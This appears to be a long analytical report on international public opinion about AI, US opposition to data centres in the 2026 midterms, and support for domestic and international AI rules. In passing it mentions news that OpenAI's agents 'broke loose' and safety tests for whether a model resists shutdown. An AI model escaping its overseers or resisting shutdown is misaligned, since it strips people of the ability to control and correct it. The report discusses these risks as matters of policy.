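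Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their broader values, leaving out their opinions of AI. The share who viewed AI favourably ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable group to 62.2% in the most favourable. Values do matter, but even groups with very different outlooks on life are only about 13 points apart on AI. Since AI is itself a technology, the main finding also doesn't explain why some people, or some countries, are more hopeful about technology in the first place.

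### Trust in government

Someone who expects officials to stop harmful uses of AI has less reason to worry about it. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered by Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index. The average was 54%, and trust was highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Income can't explain why Singapore is optimistic about AI despite being wealthy, but its high trust in government may help explain it.

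In Pew's 2025 survey, trust in regulation also appears to be linked to attitudes to AI. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%), according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Greeks were among the most concerned about AI, while Israel was one of only two countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

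This is still a correlation between national averages, and many of the answers probably have little to do with AI. In the same Pew survey, 35% of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI. If 89% trusted their country to regulate it, at least 24% expressed trust in the regulation of something they had never heard of. They were presumably expressing trust in their government, or in India. People who are content with how their country is run may be calmer about many things, including AI.

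In early 2025 Morning Consult, an American polling firm, asked about 1,000 people in each of 19 countries whether AI was a major threat to their country, a minor threat or no threat. Fear tended to be higher where people trusted the technology industry less. The United States had the second-highest level of fear and China the second-lowest. Trust in the industry had been falling steadily in developed countries, which Morning Consult links to controversies over privacy, monopoly and censorship. Americans' worry about AI may therefore partly reflect distrust of the companies that sell it.

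The closest thing to a test of cause and effect comes from studies of AI in government services. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, describes a study in which general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust or their support for policies. Their existing trust in government or in AI was a better predictor. In a Thai study from the same review, trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government overall. If that holds elsewhere, an American administration could not quickly calm people by explaining its safeguards. But both studies concern AI run by governments, which is a small part of what worries people.

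### Living near the industry

The United States has 5,427 data centres and China has 449, according to GZERO Media, which argues that fewer Chinese people have therefore experienced their drawbacks. The gap is wider per person, with about one data centre for every 63,000 Americans and one for every 3.1 million Chinese people. Each data centre counts equally, whatever its size, so these figures are a rough guide to how much land, power and water the industry uses.

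The online magazine Social Europe reports on a survey by the polling firm Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In the United States, 63% said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries. Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are calmer because the continent isn't leading the race to build frontier AI and hasn't yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI.

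But data centres probably did not create the high level of worry in the US, because the worry came first. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, while companies built data centres on a much larger scale and local opposition spread. Data centres may have given people who were already worried something nearby to oppose.

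News coverage is a more plausible link between nearness and concern. Many of the best-known AI companies are American, and their warnings and scandals reach Britons, Canadians and Australians in their own language. This could explain why the English-speaking countries resemble one another, but it can't explain the concern in Italy, Greece or Brazil. The Italian results are also hard to interpret, since Pew found half of Italians mainly concerned in 2025, while Mandate found 45% neutral or undecided about AI's merits.

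Living near the AI industry can also make people prouder of AI. China has its own frontier developers, and South Korea is one of the world's largest makers of the memory chips that AI systems need. People there may see the industry as a national success, whereas residents of an American town may see a data centre as an out-of-place warehouse that raises their electricity bills. Attitudes may depend on whether people expect a share of the gains.

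### Limits on political opposition

Chinese respondents are the most enthusiastic in the Ipsos polling, with 80% saying they are excited about AI. China's one-party system could raise that figure in two ways. Some respondents may hide their doubts, especially when asked about their country. Morning Consult acknowledges that asking whether AI threatens the country could draw more confident answers from Chinese respondents. Other respondents may answer sincerely but have heard little criticism of AI, because nobody can build a movement or a party around such criticism.

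No survey covered here separates the two effects. Researchers can measure the first with a list experiment. They show one randomly chosen group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "AI development should slow down". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Comparing that estimate with answers to a direct question would show how much people hold back.

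Even so, concern about AI is also low in some politically free countries. In the GlobeScan survey, 13% of young people in both China and Italy called AI's dangers "very serious", and the share in Japan was lower still. India, South Korea and Nigeria all hold competitive elections, and general concern about AI is low in all three. Limits on political opposition may make Chinese attitudes look more favourable than they are, and they affect how far worry can turn into backlash, but they explain little of the pattern elsewhere.

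### Age, sex and familiarity

Older people, women and people who spend less time online tend to be more concerned about AI. Poushter and colleagues report that 47% of women and 32% of men in Britain were mainly concerned in 2025, and Mandate found men more positive in all nine countries it covered. In Greece, 52% of people who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly.

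These differences within countries can explain national gaps only if the makeup of the countries' populations differs. Sex cannot explain the gaps, because women make up about half of adults nearly everywhere. Age could matter more, because India and Nigeria are much younger than Italy, but its effect is limited. In Brazil, 60% of people over 50 were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. If an extra 20 in every 100 Brazilian adults were under 35 instead of over 50, the national share would fall by about 6 points (0.2 × 28), while the gap between the United States and India was 31 points. Views also differ widely between people of the same age in different countries, with young Americans far more concerned than young Greeks.

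Familiarity with AI may be a stronger explanation. In 2025, 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semi-regularly, and the share was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Stanford HAI. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. Using AI may lead people to like it, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it, and the surveys cannot separate these effects.

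Evidence from the United States suggests that wider use of AI doesn't reduce worry about it. AI tools spread quickly after 2022, yet the share of Americans who were mainly excited about AI fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Among Americans aged 14 to 29, the share who felt excited fell 14 points in a year to 22%, while the share who felt angry rose nine points to 31%, according to a Gallup survey cited by GZERO Media. Morning Consult found that higher-income Americans use AI more and are also more likely to see it as a threat.

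Worry about jobs may even grow as people learn more about AI. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links the greater job fears in rich countries to higher awareness of AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier finding that well-informed people are often more excited, since someone who uses AI every day may enjoy it and also see more clearly that it could do her job.

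### Will the gap last?

Opinion has changed more slowly than the technology. Ipsos (2026) found that attitudes have not shifted much since a sudden movement between the 2022 and 2023 waves of its survey. But attitudes in some countries have changed a lot. In India, according to Stanford HAI, the share of people who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two points.

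Concern also rose in several countries that were already worried. Between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people who were mainly concerned rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, 49% to 53% in Australia, 48% to 52% in Brazil and 50% to 52% in the United States. Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so a change must exceed roughly four points to be clear, and only Canada's does. The share also rose in Hungary, according to Horváth's (2026) article *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* on the news site 444. If worry is rising in both the most and the least worried countries, the gap between them could stay about as wide as it is.

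Horváth adds that Pew's partners did these interviews between February and mid-May 2026, before the news that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken loose. The incident made the dangers of AI much more prominent in public debate. Its effect on opinion outside the United States is still unclear, but it could be large where many people have only just heard of AI.

If the gap between countries narrows, the most likely reason is worry about jobs. In India, Indonesia and Malaysia, as in Canada, France and Sweden, adults under 35 are more worried than older people about AI taking jobs, according to The News International. Older people are usually the more worried group when asked about AI in general. These young people will make up a growing share of the workforce and electorate in countries that now seem calm about AI.

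Their fears may prove justified sooner than one would expect from the World Bank's 4.5% figure. A joint study of 135 countries by the Bank and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, finds that disruption in developing economies may come before productivity gains, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. Workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while those whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection. The jobs at risk are few, but they often include formal, better-quality service jobs, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes. People in these jobs tend to be educated and live in cities, so they would find it easier than farmers or market traders to make their discontent felt.

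Visible benefits could lead people to view AI more favourably. The World Bank argues that poorer countries don't need large models or big data centres, and that small, cheap tools could help doctors make diagnoses and farmers choose crops. But in sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, so many people there may hear about AI's effect on office jobs well before they benefit from it.

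## How strong is the American backlash, and what does it ask for?

About half of Americans have been mainly concerned about AI since 2023, but organised opposition is newer and mostly targets data centres. It spread quickly in 2026, through street protests, state pauses on permits and dozens of local votes. Most of the people involved want lower electricity bills and a say over local land and water, and an international agreement on AI could do little about either.

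### Opinion since 2021

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center. That share jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since, but only because shifts among younger and older people have offset each other.

| % mainly concerned | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
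| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Fear of job losses may explain part of the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Other pollsters get different totals but the same balance of opinion. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents, excluding polls that anyone can sign up to answer. More people were negative than positive in all five. The most positive answers came from a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives and 34% said it would do more good than harm. Strong opinions were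 mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

It is less clear whether opinion of AI itself got worse during 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 49% and 41% the previous December. But Quinnipiac's harm figure was almost the same in September as in March, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* describes views of AI as stable between early spring and summer. These results are compatible if most of the change came in the winter.

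Opinion of data centres changed much more. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose 12 points to 61%. In Navigator's polling it rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed.

By autumn, most Americans wanted AI companies to go more slowly. In October, 64% said in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac also found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question tests support better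 than most because it mentions a drawback, although few people would feel that drawback directly.

### Protests, pauses and local votes

On 18 July 2026, opponents of data centres held a nationwide day of protest. GZERO Media's coverage shows demonstrators in Fredericksburg, Virginia. Annenberg describes rallies in dozens of states and says that both Texas and New York have paused permits for large data centres. New York's pause is temporary, but the city of Monterey Park has banned data centres outright.

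The largest test of the backlash came in the midterm congressional elections on 3 November. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected all 13 that favoured data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development.

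An organiser with Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, said that measures in several Ohio towns passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

The 40–1 score is weaker evidence of national opinion than it looks, because disputes over data centres usually reach the ballot in places where people are already fighting about one or have watched a neighbouring town do so. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Nine of the 41 were non-binding. Still, a poll in October found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres, so opinion in the towns that voted was probably close to opinion in the rest of the state.

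Several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, which would still block any site built to train frontier AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) mentions one proposed data centre that might use 9 gigawatts, 360 times the Ohio towns' limit. But a developer rejected by one town can try another, so only statewide limits would do much to slow construction nationally.

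### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock reports that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses on construction.

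Ruddock also cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Democrats gained seats in much of the country in November, including in places where data centres were hardly an issue, so their candidates' positions on AI may have helped them little. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

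The industry's election spending is similarly hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that super PACs (funds that can spend without limit on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates) for the two industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of the spending to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but so did many other Republicans. The results show that the money was not enough to save those candidates in a bad year for their party, but not that voters punished them for taking it.

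When pollsters ask people directly how much AI matters to their vote, it comes well below the leading issues, but the gap depends on how many issues people can choose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two October polls in which people could rate many issues as important. Navigator asked about priorities for the president and Congress. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports senior congressional staff's guesses at voters' top three issues.

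| Poll, 2026 | AI or data centres | A leading issue |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October: important to my vote | 35% (AI) | 85% (the economy) |
| Gallup, October: extremely important to my vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | 47% (the war in Iran) |
| Navigator, September: policy priority | 16% (AI) | 60% (inflation and the cost of living) |
| Congressional staff, spring: voters' top three | 6% (AI and data centres) | 93% (inflation and the cost of living) |

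AI does even worse when people can give only their main concern. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of them.

These figures probably understate the issue's influence a little. Someone who thinks a data centre has raised her electricity bill may tell a pollster that she cares about the cost of living, and candidates such as Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, made that connection for voters. The share naming AI as a priority in Navigator's polling has also grown, from 7% in December 2025 to more than twice that in September. Even so, a senator who opposed an AI treaty would have little reason to fear losing her seat over it.

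### What Americans want done

The American demands fall into roughly five groups, and they differ in how much an international agreement could help.

Local campaigns against data centres focus mainly on electricity and water. When Navigator asked Americans about data centres, 44% worried that they would use too much energy and raise bills, 38% that they would use up scarce water, and 24% objected to secrecy and to residents' lack of a say. Town councils, state regulators and courts decide nearly all of these issues. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, for the first time since 1996. An international agreement could require companies to publish how much power and water they use, and common rules might discourage companies from moving to countries with weaker ones. But such an agreement would not lower local electricity bills, and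 many poorer countries welcome data centres as a source of investment.

In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities. The remedies governments usually discuss, such as retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes on the companies that gain, are domestic, but a country that restrains automation on its own may lose business to one that doesn't. The International Labour Organization's treaties mostly set minimum standards for things like hours and safety. None stops employers from adopting labour-saving machines, and a treaty that did so looks very unlikely.

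Parents and child-safety groups have taken their demands mainly to legislatures. California, for instance, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for minors. Each country can regulate the products sold to its own children without a treaty. International cooperation matters more for stopping people who use AI to make sexual images of children and share them across borders. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which the United States has joined, already requires its members to outlaw such material.

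Misinformation is partly a cross-border problem, since a fake video can come from anywhere. In a 2025 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. Governments could agree on a common technical standard for labelling AI-made content, so that software in one country recognises labels added in another. Agreeing on which content to ban would be much harder, and the US Constitution's protection of free speech would keep the American government out of many such bans.

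Preventing loss of control over AI is the demand that best fits an international agreement, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in every country and each developer fears stopping alone. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An agreement that set safety tests for frontier models could address both worries, for instance by checking whether a model helps people build weapons and whether it resists being shut down.

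So an agreement could do most about the danger that figures least in the local campaigns. Polling by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, suggests that the two are more closely connected than they look. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 57% would keep out a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would keep out one that came with safety guardrails. Some opponents may therefore be objecting to AI itself, and opposing data centres because they are the only part of it they can vote on.

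The result is only limited evidence that people care about safety rules in particular, because almost any benefit attached to an unpopular project will make it more popular. A pollster could test this by offering safety rules to one random group and cheaper electricity to another. If cheaper electricity reduced opposition just as much, the safety rules would have no special importance.

### What has changed in federal policy

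Opponents have won one visible concession from the White House, on electricity. In his February 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump said he was working with technology companies to keep data centres from raising Americans' bills, and several companies later pledged to cover their own power costs, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The pledge is voluntary and does not limit the models that companies train.

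The administration has otherwise continued to back the industry. According to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026), opposition had grown enough by late August to bring Trump to the industry's defence. He has also rejected a slowdown, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. By contrast, 65% of Americans said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

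In Congress, opponents of the AI industry have been better at blocking bills than at passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote protected the state laws and local measures that followed, though many senators were defending their states' powers as much as responding to worry about AI.

The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new majorities also may not make AI a priority. Navigator found that only 13% of Americans thought Democrats in Congress were focused on AI, and that many trusted neither party to handle it.

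The states have done more, but the Constitution forbids them to make treaties. A pause in Georgia or Maine could therefore influence an international agreement only by changing what the federal government wants or what companies are willing to accept.

### Is it broad and lasting, or shallow and local?

Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes scattered local disputes growing into a national, cross-party movement that could slow America's race for AI supremacy. Polling also shows concern in both parties. In Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI, and only about one in ten in each party were mainly excited. Worry has stayed at about this level for more than three years while use of AI spread, and 55% of Americans now use it at least once a week.

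The case that the backlash is shallow rests on what people do about that worry. Most of the votes and permit pauses concerned data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose sharply while views of AI stayed the same, which suggests that the building boom, rather than a new fear of the technology, produced the surge of activity in 2026. Companies can also avoid opposition based on electricity and water by paying for their own power, recycling water or building somewhere more remote.

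Opposition to local data centres rose 26 points in nine months in Navigator's polling, but opinion that changes this quickly can also change back. The level of opposition also depends heavily on the question. In September, 72% told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. In a Politico poll reported in July, only 41% would oppose one within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January (Wilkins, 2026, *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*). Many people evidently have no firm view until a developer proposes something nearby.

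The backlash could also become polarised. Half of Trump's 2024 voters view AI favourably, compared with 39% of Kamala Harris's, and most of the successful candidates who campaigned against data centres were Democrats. If Republican voters come to see the issue as a Democratic cause, the movement could lose the cross-party support that distinguishes it. Opposition to data centres is less vulnerable to this for now, since 53% of Republicans view them unfavourably.

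Americans' worry about AI looks likely to last, partly because young people are growing more concerned. The organised opposition is more fragile, because much of it is directed at construction sites that companies can move or make more acceptable. Few voters have yet had to choose between a candidate who would restrain frontier models and one who would not, so nobody knows how many would change their vote over the issue.

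## Do people who view AI favourably oppose rules for it?

People who view AI favourably mostly do not oppose rules for it. People who think AI is risky want stricter rules than people who don't, but people in countries where AI is popular also tend to agree that it needs regulating. Support for international rules is weaker and less certain.

People who view AI favourably may support some rules and oppose others. For example, a nurse in Delhi who likes AI may well agree that a company should test a medical chatbot before selling it, but have no opinion on a treaty that caps the size of the models American and Chinese companies train. She may object if the treaty delays a cheap tool for reading X-rays at her clinic. Researchers have good evidence on support for safety rules, less on support for binding international limits, and very little on what people would give up for either.

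### Safety rules are popular even where AI is

The best recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people online in seven countries and asked how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table sets their results beside Pew's 2025 figures for concern about AI. The last column gives the results of an experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

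| Country | Mainly concerned about AI | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Preferred level for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | not surveyed | 5.59 | national |
| Britain | 39% | 5.54 | international |
| United States | 50% | 5.40 | no clear preference |
| Germany | 29% | 5.30 | international |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | international |
| South Africa | 30% | 5.07 | international |
| India | 19% | 4.77 | international |

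Support for regulation does not closely follow worry about AI. Germans were much less worried than Brazilians but supported regulation just as much. Support was highest in China, where respondents to Ipsos' polling were also the most enthusiastic about AI. India fits the campaigners' assumption best because Indians were the least worried and the least supportive of regulation, but their average support was still above the neutral point of 4.

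The Chinese average may be too high, because this question is open to agreement bias and Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the survey higher than people elsewhere did. For them, agreeing that AI needs regulation also means agreeing with their government, which already regulates it.

The Indian average is imprecise because the online panel contained few people with little education. To correct for this, the polling company counted some respondents up to 17 times as heavily as the average one. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the number of respondents by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights, which gives 2,060 ÷ (1 + 2.39²), or about 307. The Indian average is therefore about as precise as one from a simple random sample of that size, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, which still leaves India above the neutral point.

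Other surveys also find wide support for regulation. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of people said AI needed it. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* describes a clear majority for government regulation in every region, with the strongest support in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most positive about AI's benefits. The magazine's explanation is that people welcome a new technology when they expect good government to keep it accountable, but agreement bias could produce the same pattern. South Africans were less supportive than average in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, which is a reason for caution about the regional ranking.

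Within countries, people who saw AI as a risk to society supported regulation more than people who saw it as an opportunity. Support was also higher among people who were older, richer, better educated or more knowledgeable about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg's statistical model also suggests how low support goes. It predicts a score of 4.4, slightly in favour of regulation, for a British man under 35 who sees AI as an opportunity, knows little about it, has little education and a low income, and is not in the workforce. Almost all of his characteristics are associated with low support. The same man in India would be close to neutral.

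### Choosing between safety and innovation

Respondents can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also had them choose between proposals in a conjoint experiment. In this type of experiment, researchers show people pairs of made-up proposals with randomly varied features and use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Each person saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

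The proposals varied in whether their purpose was to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Safety was by far the most important feature. Proposals aimed at safety won 56% of the time, and those aimed at innovation won 44%. These figures understate the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time ((56 − 0.43 × 50) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 61).

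The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but by too little to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China put more weight on technology-driven growth. These differences are the clearest sign that publics in countries more hopeful about AI would accept looser limits on it, though even there people did not choose innovation over safety.

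Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules for AI. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. In countries where people doubt that the state can manage a complicated technology, they may look to companies instead, so support for "regulation" there is not always support for government control.

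The effect of safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Ministers and senior officials belong to the first group and spend much of their time with others in it, so they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety.

### Fear of AI does not make people want international rules

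In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 76% of people wanted international laws on AI, slightly more than the 69% who wanted regulation by their own government. The study did not ask people to choose between the two. Lundgren and Tallberg did, and found that the preference for international rules was only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety. By the same calculation as before, the international proposal won about 53% of the pairs in which one proposal was international and the other national.

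People in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and Britain preferred international rules for AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The United States and China are also the two countries that lead the development of frontier AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences also tend to reflect their country's competitive position.

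People who saw AI as risky were much more likely to choose safety over innovation, but hardly more likely to choose international rules over national ones. The preference for international rules depended more on people's general attitude to cooperation. It was sizeable among people who thought their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, and almost absent among those who disagreed.

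If this holds outside the survey, campaigners who frighten people about AI may win support for strict domestic rules but not for a treaty. To build support for a treaty, they would also have to persuade people that other countries will comply.

The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, presumably because an enemy's weapons are an obvious foreign threat. But even on warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans remained undecided.

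A favourable view of AI may help with trust between rivals. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least. People who thought AI was good for society, and people who supported international cooperation, trusted a wider range of actors, including the rival. These people may just be more trusting in general, so making someone like AI more might not make them trust the rival government. Still, the finding is the opposite of what the campaigners' argument would predict.

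### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In many countries, people trust their own government on AI more than any foreign one. Pew's 2025 survey asked about trust in people's own country and in three outside powers.

Poushter and colleagues report that, across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Distrust of China (60%) and of the United States (48%) was more common than trust. A median of 48% trusted the EU even in countries outside it, so its lead did not come only from its own citizens.

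The order was different in 2026, when a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International. China was the most trusted in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

The 53% and 34% figures for trust in the EU cover different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust fell that much in a year. The 2025 median covered 25 countries, many of them European, while the newer finding covered 12 places, according to CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). CGTN is China's state broadcaster and has good reason to publicise the result, but the finding is Pew's. A proper comparison would use only countries that answered the question in both years.

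Moira Fagan of Pew offers a likely reason for China's lead, which is that overall opinions of China have improved in many middle-income countries over the past year. People are probably judging the country more than its AI rules, as they do with their own governments. Trust in a regulator could therefore change with a trade dispute or a war unrelated to AI.

No single power has the confidence of most people everywhere, which makes an international agreement harder. An American-led treaty would start with more distrust than trust in the typical country Pew surveyed in 2025, and a Chinese-led one would do worse.

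### Which international agreement would people choose?

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested several kinds of international agreement by showing people pairs of proposals with randomly chosen features, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China, which account for more than three-quarters of global investment in AI.

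| Feature of the agreement | Options |
|---|---|
| How many of 195 countries take part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who leads the drafting | the United Nations (UN), the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together |
| How countries enforce it | globally, among several countries, domestically, or not at all |
| What it covers | user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI's risks in general |

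These options make 480 possible agreements (4 × 5 × 4 × 6). Because the features were combined at random, any difference in how often people chose UN-led and Chinese-led proposals can be attributed to who led them rather than to another feature, such as the number of members.

People's strongest preference was for agreements with many member countries, and in every country they preferred the UN as leader. They also strongly supported some forms of enforcement. The preference for the UN fits Pew's trust figures, because a UN-led agreement avoids having to choose between Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

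Each feature had a modest effect. Proposals containing a given feature won roughly 40% to 55% of the time in each country, where 50% would mean the feature made no difference. But the effects add up, so a UN-led agreement with 160 members and real enforcement would do a good deal better than one with 40 members and no enforcement.

This is a problem for PauseAI's idea of starting a treaty with a handful of countries, because the public prefers broad participation from the start. That is probably because people doubt that a small group can control a global technology, or dislike being bound while others are not. Organisers could reply that a small agreement can be written to take effect only once enough countries have joined, and that people might judge it by its planned membership.

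When Gallego and colleagues asked people which dangers of AI worried them most, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most often. Yet the agreements people chose most often were about protecting personal data. The researchers could not explain this difference, but wondered whether people think international rules would work better for data than for weapons or jobs.

The experiment is limited as evidence about restraining frontier AI because none of its options would have capped or paused the development of powerful models. The survey also predates the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. The researchers presented the results in conference slides and invited corrections, so the exact estimates may change.

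### Pauses and bans

Pollsters have asked about stopping AI development mostly in the United States and Britain. Quinnipiac's question about stopping or slowing development has no well-known equivalent in India, Indonesia or Nigeria, so nobody yet knows whether people there would support a pause.

The closest thing to a worldwide poll on an AI ban is a late-2020 Ipsos survey about weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Across 28 countries, 61% of people opposed their use and 21% supported it, though in India more people were in favour than against. The survey probably overstates how many would back a pause on AI, because a ban on one kind of weapon is much easier to support than a halt to a general-purpose technology that people use every day. But it shows that large majorities can favour a prohibition in countries with very different attitudes to AI.

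Calls for a pause also have to compete with other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI, argue that warnings about human extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about near-term harms raised more concern than those about extinction.

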